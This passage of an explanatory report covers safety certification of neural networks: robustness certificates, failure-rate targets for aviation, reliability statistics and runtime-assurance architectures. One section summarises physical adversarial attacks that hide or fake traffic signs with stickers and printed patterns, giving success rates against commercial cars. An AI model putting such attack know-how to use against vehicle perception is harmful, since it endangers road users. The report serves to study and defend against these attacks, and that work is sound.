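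Even with such an attacker, the network may have misclassified the original image. Mangal and colleagues cite work in which networks trained for robustness were more accurate on the inputs where they were locally robust, which is some evidence that stability and correctness are linked. Cullen and colleagues add that certified adversarial examples may tend to have smaller radii, because they lie close to a decision boundary. Both tendencies could help rank inputs by risk, but neither is a guarantee. An attacker who accepts a more visible change can push the image further past the boundary.

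### Are small-perturbation certificates worth having?

Mangal and colleagues regard resistance to small changes as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. If a meaningless change to the pixels flips a decision, the network must be relying on something other than the object. They compare this to a network that calls a cat a dog because the picture contains a tennis ball. They argue that nobody can write a general formula for "looks the same to a person", and that using a second network to judge similarity would only give the attacker two networks to fool. A limit on pixel changes is at least precise enough to use in a proof. The same techniques extend to other disturbances. Rotating a picture changes many pixels by large amounts, but a verifier can limit the angle instead.

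The argument is strongest for an attacker who can edit the digital image. Someone who sticks tape on a road sign cannot control each pixel, and Mangal and colleagues concede that the usual limit allows attackers too much control in this respect and artificially restricts them in others. A network that fails the minimum requirement could therefore still handle the disturbances on the road where it is used.

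They also argue that accuracy and provable robustness need not conflict. If inputs with different correct labels are far enough apart, some function classifies all of them correctly and has a Lipschitz certificate for each. Leino proved this result and also helped develop one of the training methods that the paper recommends. The proof shows that such a function exists, but training may not find it, and the networks with the highest certified accuracy in 2026 still lose a great deal of ordinary accuracy.

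Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security and may even harm it. They expect people who hear the word "guarantee" to neglect other precautions, and call the result "security theater". They support this prediction mainly by analogy with privacy guarantees, not with a study of people who use robustness certificates. They accept that partial protection is an improvement, but think false confidence may outweigh it. The danger is greater for a customer who reads only the word "guaranteed" than for an authority that can demand the exact perturbation set.

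A second objection is that publishing certificates helps attackers, who then know not to search within the certified radius. An attacker who has the network's weights can compute the radius anyway, so secrecy helps only against attackers who see just the outputs. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

They also write that an attacker can negate a certificate by measuring changes in a different way. Their own theorem implies only that the guarantee shrinks, because a Euclidean radius still covers smaller changes to every value. However, the guarantee gives almost no protection against a sticker. A patch of 7 by 7 pixels has 147 colour values, and changing each by half its range gives a Euclidean length of about 6. Even at half that radius, Cohen and colleagues could certify few photographs. A certificate with a limit of 8/255 per pixel does not cover the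 sticker at all.

The two papers therefore agree on what a certificate proves. Mangal and colleagues expect progress on small perturbations to carry over to other threats, whereas Cullen and colleagues want researchers to start from an application and the attacks it is likely to face. Cullen and colleagues' approach fits safety approval better, because an applicant must already show that the specification is the right one. A proof about small pixel changes can be part of that argument, but the applicant still needs evidence about the disturbances the system will meet in use.

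### Proofs about camera motion, distortion and patches

Making ε larger is a poor way to cover real disturbances. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) points out that a set large enough to contain the night-time version of a daytime image also contains images no camera could produce. A network might fail on those images and still drive well at night. Researchers instead describe a disturbance with a few numbers, such as a distance or an angle, and prove a property for every value in a range.

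The 2026 competition included several such tasks. The table gives the best verifier's results, as Ladner and colleagues report them.

| Disturbance | Range | Proved | Counterexamples | Assumption about the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement of an indoor camera | Radii such as 0.00001 m or 0.00025° | 93 of 100 | 6 | A three-dimensional scan reproduces the room |
| Slanted ("sheared") handwritten digits | A small region around a typical distortion | 64 of 72 | 8 | A generative network draws realistic distortions |
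| Changing surroundings of a taxiing aircraft | Two variables, each from −0.8 to 0.8, as well as the aircraft's position and heading | 59 of 60 | 1 | A generative network draws what the camera would see |

The camera ranges are extremely small. A robot moving at one metre per second covers 0.00001 m in ten microseconds. The proofs cover more than camera motion, because the proposers recorded each pixel's lowest and highest values during the movement and let the pixels vary independently between them. A proof therefore holds for every real camera position in the range if the scan is accurate, but a counterexample may combine pixel values that never occur together.

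In the digit and aircraft examples, a generative network supplies images to the network under test, and the verifier treats the two as one network. This lets a few numbers represent a complicated change in appearance, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator cannot produce a wet taxiway at dusk, the proof does not cover the tested network's behaviour there, however wide the range of the generator's variables.

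Certified defences against patches work differently, because an attacker may print anything on a sticker. One design classifies many narrow strips of the image separately and takes a vote. Suppose the image is 32 pixels wide and the system uses 32 overlapping strips, each four pixels wide, with one starting at every column and the last few wrapping round the edge. A patch five pixels wide touches

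5 + 4 − 1 = 8 strips

At worst, all eight votes switch from the leading category to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 16. A result of 25 votes to 7 has a lead of 18, so it is safe whatever the attacker prints. A result of 24 to 8 could become a tie.

This proof holds whatever the sticker looks like, but it assumes a maximum width and a known number of stickers. Two such stickers far enough apart can touch 16 strips and reduce the lead by 32, so even a unanimous vote could become a tie. The defence also lowers accuracy, because each vote uses only an eighth of the picture.

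### Steering in fog between the test cases

Ghalan and colleagues applied the idea to networks that steer a simulated car. They used CARLA, a standard driving simulator, to train two networks for a highway and two for an urban main road (an arterial). They trained one network in each pair only on clear conditions and the other on fog, night and low sun as well. The car travelled at a constant 20 miles per hour, and its centre could stray at most 0.668 m (2.19 feet) from the middle of the lane before part of the car left it.

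They recorded a clear image and a disturbed image from exactly the same camera positions and blended them:

x(s) = clear image + s × (disturbed image − clear image), for every s from 0 to 1

The strength s is the only unknown at each position, so a verifier can bound the steering for all strengths at once. They split the range into 16 pieces and used linear bounds on each. To decide how much steering error is acceptable, they used a simple model of a car with wheelbase L travelling at speed v. If a steering error δ lasts for T seconds, the car drifts sideways by

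v² T² δ / (2L)

With T = 1.85 seconds, the steering error limit is about 0.84 degrees. A network was certified if its average deviation from its own steering in clear conditions stayed below this limit, even when the strength varied from one position to the next. On the arterial, the average covers 133 positions. Testing every combination of ten strengths across those positions would take 10¹³³ drives, but the calculation took a few minutes on one graphics processor.

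The table compares the verdicts with three simulated laps in each condition at full strength.

| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | Stayed in lane; certified | Left lane; not certified | Left lane; not certified |
| Highway, all conditions | Stayed in lane; certified | Stayed in lane; certified | Stayed in lane; certified |
| Arterial, clear only | Left lane; not certified | Left lane; not certified | Left lane; not certified |
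| Arterial, all conditions | Stayed in lane; not certified | Stayed in lane; not certified | Stayed in lane; certified |

The verdict matched the driving in 10 of 12 cases. In the other two, no single fog strength broke the limit, but strengths that varied along the road did. Real fog can be patchy, so it is reasonable to require that the limit hold for varying strengths too, although fog is unlikely to vary in the exact pattern that pushes the steering the same way at every position.

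The arterial network trained only in clear conditions produced 0.69 of the permitted average error in full-strength fog and 0.37 in full-strength low sun, so a check at full strength alone would have certified it for both. Its error peaked at intermediate strengths, reaching 1.01 times the limit at s = 0.41 for fog and 1.87 times at s = 0.60 for low sun. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the network failed between the test cases.

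Ghalan and colleagues' driving results only partly support this. The car left its lane on laps with full-strength fog and low sun, even though the average error there was within the limit. Intermediate strengths cannot explain those failures, so the criterion itself must have missed something, perhaps because errors to the left and right cancel in the average, or because the images change once the car has drifted. The team has not yet driven the intermediate conditions, so the failures predicted there are unconfirmed.

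In one certified case, on the arterial in low sun, the car strayed 2.19 feet, its entire allowance. The certificate limits only the change from the network's steering in clear conditions, where the car had already strayed 1.30 feet with the same network. Like a certificate for a classifier, a steering certificate of this kind limits the effect of a disturbance but does not cover the errors the network makes without one.

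### Is the model of the disturbance faithful?

All these proofs replace the assumption that disturbances are small with the assumption that a model reproduces them faithfully, which is hard to establish. In the standard physical model of fog, for example, light from an object fades exponentially with distance. If dense fog lets through 1% of the light from a distant lane marking, fog half as dense lets through 10%. An equal blend of the clear and foggy images keeps about 50% of the marking's contrast, about five times as much as real fog of half the density would. A proof that covers every blend of the two images therefore does not cover every density of fog.

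Ghalan and colleagues first tried the physical model. It reproduced the simulator's fog fairly well, accounting for about 85% of the variation in the road area of the image, but the network reacted far more strongly to the model's fog than to the simulator's. An image model can therefore look accurate to an engineer and still produce the wrong response from the network. They also rejected a collection of real photographs, because its clear and foggy pictures came from separate drives and differed in viewpoint as well as weather. The method was unsuitable for rain, because the simulator draws rain with random variation over time.

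The proofs therefore assume that the simulator's rendering matches real weather and that the blend matches the rendering, and no verifier can check either assumption. An applicant would have to test both, for example by comparing the network's steering on real and simulated images of the same place. The results would be experimental and would apply only to the weather, camera and roads tested.

### Attacks on real traffic signs

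Whether deliberate attacks matter in practice depends on how well they work outside the laboratory. Traffic signs are the best-studied case, because anyone can reach them and many cars read them with a camera. Attackers can use stickers or a printed poster to stop a car from recognising a real sign (a hiding attack), or they can make it recognise a sign that is not there (an appearing attack).

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) presented the first large test on commercial vehicles. They rebuilt three published hiding attacks, designed each using two publicly available networks, and tried them on four car models from 2023 and 2024 with a stop sign and a 25 mph limit sign. Only 2 of the 30 combinations worked (6.67%), whereas the original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% when an attack designed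 on one network was tried on another. Both successes were against the stop sign on the same car, in all three runs.

Part of the reason lies outside the neural network. Three of the four cars remembered a sign after seeing it for one second, and kept it in memory for at least a minute or until they had passed its position. A hiding attack must then succeed throughout the approach, while an appearing attack needs to succeed only once. If an attack has a probability x of success in each of m periods, and the periods are independent, the chances are

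hiding: xᵐ  appearing: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

If each attack has a 50% chance of success on any one camera frame, then over five frames the hiding attack, which must succeed on every frame, works 3% of the time, and the appearing attack, which needs only one, works 97% of the time. Earlier papers had averaged success over individual frames, which would give 50% for both. When Wang and colleagues rescored the three hiding attacks in which the attacker had full knowledge of the target network, their success rates fell from 57%, 87% and 48% to 7%, 45% and 5%.

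However, memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without sign memory resisted every attack, and the car that the attacks fooled had that memory. The commercial networks probably also differ from the public ones in ways that make attacks transfer poorly.

The low success rate may not hold at normal speeds either. For safety, Wang and colleagues drove at 5 miles per hour in an empty car park. If a sign is visible for 30 metres and the car needs one second to memorise it, the car gets about 13 chances at that speed but only two at 35 miles per hour. By their own formula, an attack that works 80% of the time in each one-second period would hide the sign on about 5% of the slow approaches and 65% of the fast ones. They estimate that their results represent at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate counts every car from five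 brands, but they tested one model from each of four brands.

Appearing attacks have succeeded much more often than hiding attacks. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to design patterns that look to people like logos or graffiti but that networks recognise as traffic signs. Someone could print them on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van. The patterns worked 83.3% of the time across different distances, angles, lighting and sign types, and 97% of the time on the sign-recognition systems of two leading car brands. In simulation they caused an unnecessary emergency stop in every trial. Hiding attacks worked only 6.67% of the time. The memory effect would produce such a gap, but Ma and colleagues also used a newer method, which could explain part of it. These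 success rates don't measure how often anyone attempts such attacks on the road.

A certificate for small pixel changes would have prevented very few of these attacks, because stickers and posters change part of the image by far more than any usual ε. A proof against patches might stop some hiding attacks if the stickers stayed within the assumed size and number. A fake sign is harder to exclude because it is a new object in the scene, not an altered real sign. Checking each image as it arrives may not help either. The patterns work from many distances and angles, so the network's decision about them is probably stable, and the check could certify a fake sign as readily as a real one.

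## From certificates to acceptable failure rates

A certificate covers one input, but an aviation authority also considers how often a function may fail per hour of flight. To estimate that failure rate from certificates, an engineer has to know how often the system will receive each kind of input and what happens when the network gets one wrong.

### Where the one-in-a-billion target comes from

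For a catastrophic failure condition on a large aeroplane, the target is a probability on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour, or less. The corresponding limits are 10⁻⁷ for hazardous conditions and 10⁻⁵ for major ones. The FAA traces these numbers to the British certification of Concorde in the 1960s. The British authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. It later assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and shared the allowance equally among them:

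10⁻⁶ × 10% ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each condition

The Joint Aviation Authorities, a former European body, called the figure of 100 arbitrary in their guidance. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) still consider the resulting target reasonable in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They calculate that a system that just meets the target has about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophe in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

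A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft and the people in it, such as a landing system steering towards the wrong spot without warning. A misread camera frame is only a possible cause. The target therefore limits how often the effect may occur, whatever combination of faults produces it, and does not apply to a single line of code or decision. The FAA adds that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable, and that the numerical targets apply only to "statistically controllable" hazards.

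Authorities have mostly exempted software from the target. The Joint Aviation Authorities considered their numerical method unsuitable for software because nobody can tell how many errors remain after development, so developers follow an assurance level instead. Littlewood and Strigini object that exempting software is unreasonable where engineers treat every other risk numerically. The exemption is even harder to defend for neural networks. Developers of conventional code can aim for a program with no errors, but a network that misclassifies 2% of its test images has a known error rate, which the safety analysis must account for.

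### How long a failure-free test must last

Suppose a system fails at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). Setting this chance to 5% gives

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3/T

A test of T failure-free hours therefore supports an upper bound of about 3/T on the failure rate with 95% confidence. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that this confidence means that if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%.

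For a target of 10⁻⁹, the test must run for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to 4.7 billion hours. Retraining the network would restart the count, because the tests must use the same version of the software, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out.

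Fixing faults during testing does not help enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as testers removed its bugs. Extending that trend to a target of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, they estimated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs and that finding the last one would take more than 300,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that often cause failures appear early, and the remaining ones rarely cause them. In one command and control system, testing almost twelve times as long increased the average time between failures less than fourfold.

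Simulation on many processors may make it feasible to test the system for 3 billion hours, but it measures reliability only in the simulated world. At ten camera frames a second, 3 billion hours comes to about 10¹⁴ frames. If one processor could render and classify 10,000 frames a second, 1,000 processors would finish in about four months. However, if a dangerous situation occurs once in 100 million hours and the simulator leaves it out, the system can pass the test with a failure rate ten times the target.

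Standards differ on what to do about this. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes one that gives no guidance on predicting software reliability from development data, because the available methods did not produce trustworthy results. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that extremely high reliability is hard to show this way.

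### What prior evidence can add

An assessor usually knows something about a system before the test starts. Bayesian statistics combines this prior belief with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini first calculate what an assessor can conclude with no prior knowledge. After T failure-free hours, the chance of surviving another t hours is

T / (T + t)

so there is only a 50% chance of another failure-free period as long as the test. Evidence about the developer's methods adds less than one might hope. If all of the last ten projects met their reliability target, the same kind of calculation gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it, which leaves a chance of about 8% that it falls short. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining such evidence with failure-free testing gives more confidence, but not dramatically more.

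Conservative Bayesian inference works from a partial belief, which an engineer may be able to state without being able to describe a complete probability distribution. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below 10⁻³". Infinitely many distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

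Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a system contains no fault that could cause the failure, and wants to show that the failure rate is at most p. In the worst case, any faulty system has a rate just above p, where a test is least likely to expose it. After T failure-free hours, the assessor's confidence in the claim is then

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−pT))

The assessor's confidence reaches 95% when T is about 0.75/p, a quarter of the time needed without prior evidence. For a target of 10⁻⁵, this shortens the test from 300,000 hours to 75,000, which a fleet could manage. For 10⁻⁹, the test still takes 750 million hours, and testing for only 10,000 hours leaves confidence at almost exactly 90%. The method therefore greatly reduces the testing needed to support modest claims, but for a target of 10⁻⁹ nearly all the confidence must come from the prior evidence.

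An assessor can also limit claims to a fixed period ahead. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method called confidence bootstrapping, in which an operator starts with a small deployment and expands it as safe operation accumulates. With the same 90% prior confidence, T failure-free hours imply at least a 97% chance of surviving another T hours, compared with 50% for an assessor with no prior knowledge. A 3% chance of failure may be acceptable for a delivery robot, but not if the failure would be an air crash. To conclude after 10,000 failure-free hours that the chance of failure in the next hour is below 10⁻⁹, the assessor would need to have been 99.997% sure from the start that the system had no such fault.

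A proof that covers every input the system can receive is one of the few kinds of evidence that could justify such strong prior confidence, but proofs for image networks cover far fewer inputs.

### Certified and uncertified inputs

Let c be the share of inputs at which the network has a certificate, q its error rate on those inputs, and r its error rate on the rest. Its overall error rate is

c × q + (1 − c) × r

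The standard CIFAR-10 network in the 2026 competition report by Ladner and colleagues classified 83.54% of images correctly at ε = 2/255, and had a certificate for 66.04% of all images. That count includes only correctly classified images, so q = 0, and all the errors fall on the remaining 34%, where the network is wrong about 48% of the time:

0.66 × 0 + 0.34 × 0.48 ≈ 0.165

An engineer could find the 16.5% error rate on undisturbed test images by counting mistakes, and the proofs do not lower it. They show that the error rate on these images is at most about 34% under any disturbance within the perturbation set. Both rates are too high for any safety function.

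A network that was certified on 99.99% of inputs and always right on those would have an error rate of at most 10⁻⁴ per input. If every error were catastrophic, then even at one decision an hour, to meet a limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, the network could be wrong on no more than one in 100,000 of its uncertified inputs.

Such a network would still need just as long a flight test, because all its failures would come from uncertified inputs, which would turn up in flight no more often than before. If testers could pick out the uncertified inputs and test only those, they would need one ten-thousandth as many test inputs. But they would need a realistic sample of the inputs that are rarest and hardest to anticipate.

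The assumption that q = 0 is also hard to justify in service, because certified decisions can be wrong. If a developer checks 10,000 certified images and finds no mistakes, they can claim only that q is up to 3 × 10⁻⁴ under the 3/T rule (with images in place of hours), which is three times the uncertified share. The developer would also need about 30,000 test images, all correct and certified, to support the figure of 99.99%.

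### From one frame to one hour

A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. If any single wrong frame were fatal, the network's error rate could be at most

10⁻⁹ / 36,000 ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per frame

The per-frame limit is somewhat looser for a system used only briefly. For a failure that matters only in one phase of flight, the FAA applies the limit per flight. A runway detector that works for the last three minutes of an approach processes 1,800 frames, so it could be wrong on at most a fraction of about 6 × 10⁻¹³ of them.

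Tracking helps much more. Most systems that follow objects combine many frames, so one wrong frame need not matter. Suppose a system fails only if N frames in a row are wrong. If 1% of frames are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of seven wrong frames in a row is

0.01⁷ = 10⁻¹⁴

which meets the target for the full hour. Seven frames take 0.7 seconds, so a fairly ordinary network would seem to be enough.

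But errors in neighbouring frames are not independent, because low sun or an unusually painted lorry stays in view and can cause another error in the next frame. The table shows how many frames the system would need if 1% of frames are wrong overall and an error in one frame makes an error in the next more likely.

| Chance that the frame after a wrong one is also wrong | Frames needed | Time at ten frames a second |
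|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 7 | 0.7 seconds |
| 50% | 40 | 4 seconds |
| 90% | 254 | 25 seconds |
| 99% | 2,649 | 4.4 minutes |

A car at motorway speed travels about 760 metres in 25 seconds, which is too far to wait before reacting to an obstacle. This model is also optimistic, because it assumes that every error eventually ends. If the network never recognises a certain kind of lorry, and a car meets one in its path once every million hours, the failure rate is at least 10⁻⁶ per hour, however many frames the system combines.

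Robustness can make wrong decisions last longer. If a network misclassifies a frame and is locally robust at that frame, it also misclassifies every other frame in the perturbation set around it.

Engineers cannot establish independence by testing either. Butler and Finelli show this for programs that separate teams write for the same task, but the argument also applies to frames. Suppose each of two programs fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. If they instead fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably show no joint failure, and engineers who assumed independence would overestimate the system's reliability a thousandfold.

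*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to this problem. The assessor states how likely it is that one failure makes the next more or less probable, and so does not have to assume that test outcomes are independent. But the assessor still needs evidence for those beliefs.

### Why an attacker breaks the calculation

A failure rate is an average over the inputs a system receives in use. An input that occurs once in 10²⁰ frames hardly affects the rate, even if the network always gets that input wrong. But an attacker can look for that input and present it every time.

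The 1,000-input linear classifier from the explanation of adversarial examples shows how far apart the two figures can be. An attacker who changes every input by 2/255 can shift its score by 0.078, which is enough to change the decision every time if the score is 0.039 from the boundary. If each input instead moves up or down at random by the same amount, the chance that the decision changes is less than 10⁻⁵⁴, low enough to meet any practical failure target for random noise.

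Estimating how often attacks occur does not solve the problem, because the 3/T rule assumes a constant failure rate and attackers change their behaviour when they find something that works. A sticker that fools one model of car costs almost nothing to copy, so the rate of attacks could go from zero to thousands a day without any change to the car. A billion failure-free hours before anyone discovered the sticker would be no evidence about the failure rate afterwards.

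A worst-case proof avoids this difficulty because it holds for any disturbance the attacker chooses within the perturbation set. The certified share, however, is an average over images. It limits the success rate of an attacker who must alter whatever image comes next, but many attackers can choose the place and time. Someone who knows that the network has no certificate for a certain junction at dusk can wait there until dusk. Against that attacker, a certified share of 99.99% may offer little more protection than one of 66%.

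The worst case is often too strict a standard for accidental disturbances. An authority worried about sensor noise could reasonably accept the linear classifier at this input, but one worried about sabotage could not. An applicant should therefore state which risk a robustness claim addresses before citing a certificate or a failure rate as evidence.

### Weighting robustness by operating conditions

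Some researchers combine robustness with an operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input occurs in use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, divide the input space into small cells. For each cell they estimate how often the network gives the wrong answer and how often the system will meet inputs from that cell. The probability of misclassification per input is then

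(frequency of cell 1 × error rate in cell 1) + (frequency of cell 2 × error rate in cell 2) + …

Littlewood and Strigini point out that when software succeeds on one input, we normally can't infer anything about how it handles neighbouring inputs. Robustness evidence is useful here because a certificate allows that inference within one perturbation set. If a cell lies entirely inside the set and has a single right answer, one correct and certified input shows that the model is correct on the whole cell.

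The following numbers are invented. Each row groups many cells.

| Conditions | Share of inputs | Error rate | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Dusk | 9% | 1% | 0.09% |
| Fog | 1% | 20% | 0.20% |

The total error rate is 0.38%. Proofs that ruled out every error in clear daylight would cover 90% of the inputs but reduce the total only to 0.29%. Halving the errors in fog would reduce it slightly more. At an airport with fog 5% of the time and clear daylight 86%, the total would rise to about 1.2% with the same network and the same proofs. A reliability figure therefore applies only to a particular network in a particular place, and the operator has to check that the profile stays accurate.

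Zhao and colleagues give their estimates with confidence levels, but they demonstrated their prototype only on simplified case studies. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so an assessor could examine only a tiny fraction of the cells for a full camera image. A target of 10⁻⁹ also depends on very rare conditions, whose frequencies are uncertain.

### How much of the argument a proof could carry

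The case for a proof is strongest when a network has few inputs and engineers can specify what it must do. For a network with five inputs, like those in ACAS Xu, a verifier might prove the required behaviour for the whole operating region, which would make the certified share 100%. The proof would also cover correctness, because the specification describes the right behaviour and not just a stable decision. It could replace nearly all statistical testing of that property, but engineers would still need evidence about the sensors, the specification and the rest of the aircraft.

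Certificates provide a small share of the error reduction a camera network needs. Going from a network that is always wrong to one that makes 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ errors per frame means reducing the error rate by more than 13 factors of ten. Certifying 66% of inputs provides less than half of one factor. Certifying the hypothetical 99.99% would provide four, but only if every certified decision were correct. Tracking, backup systems and evidence about operating conditions would have to provide the rest.

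Doubt about the proof itself also limits what it can contribute. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue that assessors can rarely be certain of a safety claim and should treat their confidence formally. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that a bug in the verifier or a mistake in the specification invalidates a proof, and that the system would then fail once in 10,000 hours. Even if the system never fails when the proof is valid, the average failure rate over both possibilities is

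0.001 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per hour

or 100 times the target. Littlewood and Strigini add that a faulty proof reveals nothing about the true failure rate, which could be very high or very low.

Much conventional flight software would fail the same calculation, yet authorities approve it based on its development process. Rejecting a proof about a neural network solely because it cannot demonstrate 10⁻⁹ would be inconsistent. An authority could instead count the proof as part of the learning assurance, but it would then have to decide how much other evidence to require. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) lists the evidence that NASA researchers consider necessary for learned aircraft components, including robustness, representative data and formal verification, but does not specify how much is enough for a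 given level of criticality.

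## Backup controllers, runtime checks and whole-system proofs

Engineers can sometimes make a system safe while proving almost nothing about its network. They let the network act only while a simpler component could still prevent an accident, and they prove that the simpler component works. This arrangement is called the Simplex architecture, or runtime assurance. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant for testing complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating controllers without stopping the system.

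### Handing over in time

A Simplex system has an advanced controller, a safe controller and a runtime monitor that switches control between them. The advanced controller does the normal work and may be an unverified neural network. The safe controller is simple and verified, and often it only brings the vehicle to a halt. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safe controller does not have to do the same job as the advanced one. A shuttle's fallback, for example, may stop at the kerb without knowing the route.

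The switching rule is the difficult part. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it violates no safety limit, and recoverable if the safe controller can keep the system safe from there on. A car travelling towards a wall ten metres away at motorway speed is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything, but the state isn't recoverable because the car can't brake in time. The monitor must switch while the state is still recoverable, with a margin for how much the state can change before the next check.

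Suppose a driverless shuttle is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its safe controller brakes at 5 m/s², which stops the shuttle in 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres. The monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take 0.4 seconds to respond, so half a second can pass between the last successful check and the start of braking. The network may do the worst possible thing in that time, which is to accelerate at the shuttle's maximum of 2 m/s²:

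distance covered = 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 m

speed reached = 20 + 2 × 0.5 = 21 m/s

braking distance = 21² / (2 × 5) = 44.1 m

The monitor must therefore order braking whenever the obstacle is closer than 54.35 metres.

| Speed | Stopping distance with immediate braking | Distance at which the monitor must switch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 17.4 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 54.4 m |
| 30 m/s | 90 m | 111.4 m |

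This proof does not use the network's weights. It still holds if an adversarial example makes the network accelerate towards the obstacle, because the calculation already assumes that it will. But the proof does depend on the braking force. If a wet road halves that force, a shuttle that switched at 54.35 metres could still hit the obstacle at almost 15 m/s.

Vehicles that steer among moving traffic need a more complicated rule. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a monitor that repeatedly computes every position the vehicle could reach in the near future. The monitor switches to the safe controller if any of these positions overlaps an obstacle or a position another vehicle could reach.

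The safe controller may itself be hard to prove safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace the advance proof with checks during operation. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that such a system can always return to the last safe path it computed. Before carrying out a command from the network, the shuttle's computer would plan an emergency stop that could follow it, and store the plan if the path was clear. If it could not find a safe stop at the next step, it would carry out the stored one. Mehmood and colleagues proved their design safe and applied it to groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks. The networks sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the checks prevented collisions. The guarantee holds only if the aircraft move as the computer predicts.

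### The aviation standard and two trials

The standards organisation ASTM sets out this pattern, mainly for unmanned aircraft, in *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021). Under the standard, runtime assurance can replace or supplement the usual assurance during development. The unproved part can be a neural network, a commercial component or a human pilot. One of its examples is the ground-collision avoidance system on US Air Force F-16s, which takes control from the pilot when impact is imminent, flies a recovery manoeuvre and then returns control.

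The standard adds an input manager, which checks incoming data before the monitor and the fallback use it. It also defines where the protection applies:

coverage = (conditions where a monitor works) ∩ (conditions where a fallback works)

If the monitor works only in daylight and the fallback works only below 25 m/s, the system is protected only in daylight and below 25 m/s. The designer must keep the system within these conditions and account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. ASTM also warns designers against using the pattern to make up for a poorly designed network.

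*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a Collins Aerospace demonstration that followed the standard's 2017 edition. A network used camera images to estimate an aircraft's distance from the runway centreline and guide its steering. Separate monitors estimated the same distance from satellite navigation, conventional image processing and inertial sensors. The system chose the estimate with the smallest error, predicted where the aircraft would come to rest, and ordered it to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to recover, which avoided unnecessary stops on the runway. The team deliberately trained one network only on morning images. When they ran it in the afternoon, the monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

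Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) tested the monitoring half of the pattern in a German flight trial, reported in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*. They flew a drone in place of an air taxi and used a network to detect people on the landing site. The monitor accepted the network's output only at heights of 20 to 50 metres, at speeds up to 10 m/s and with the camera within 10 degrees of its normal downward position. Over 12 flights the drone took 6,993 pictures of mannequins and runway, and the team labelled 587 of them by hand.

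| Pictures | Share of detections that were right | Share of mannequins found |
|---|---|---|
| All 587 | 74% | 51% |
| Only those within the monitored limits | 96% | 87% |

The team had deliberately flown too high, too fast and with the camera tilted by 45 degrees, so the size of the improvement depends partly on how many bad pictures they took. The monitor also cannot detect when the network misses someone. Even within the limits, the network missed 13% of the mannequins, so a landing system would need another way to find the people it misses. The team did not test a handover either, because they had not connected the monitor to the autopilot.

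On one flight, Torens and colleagues put layers of adhesive tape over the lens to imitate a faulty camera. A simple count of edges separated the blurred pictures, which scored at most 0.01, from the rest, which scored at least 0.1. A monitor this simple is easy to check, but an adversarial example would probably pass it, because it need not blur the picture or change its brightness.

### Where the pattern breaks

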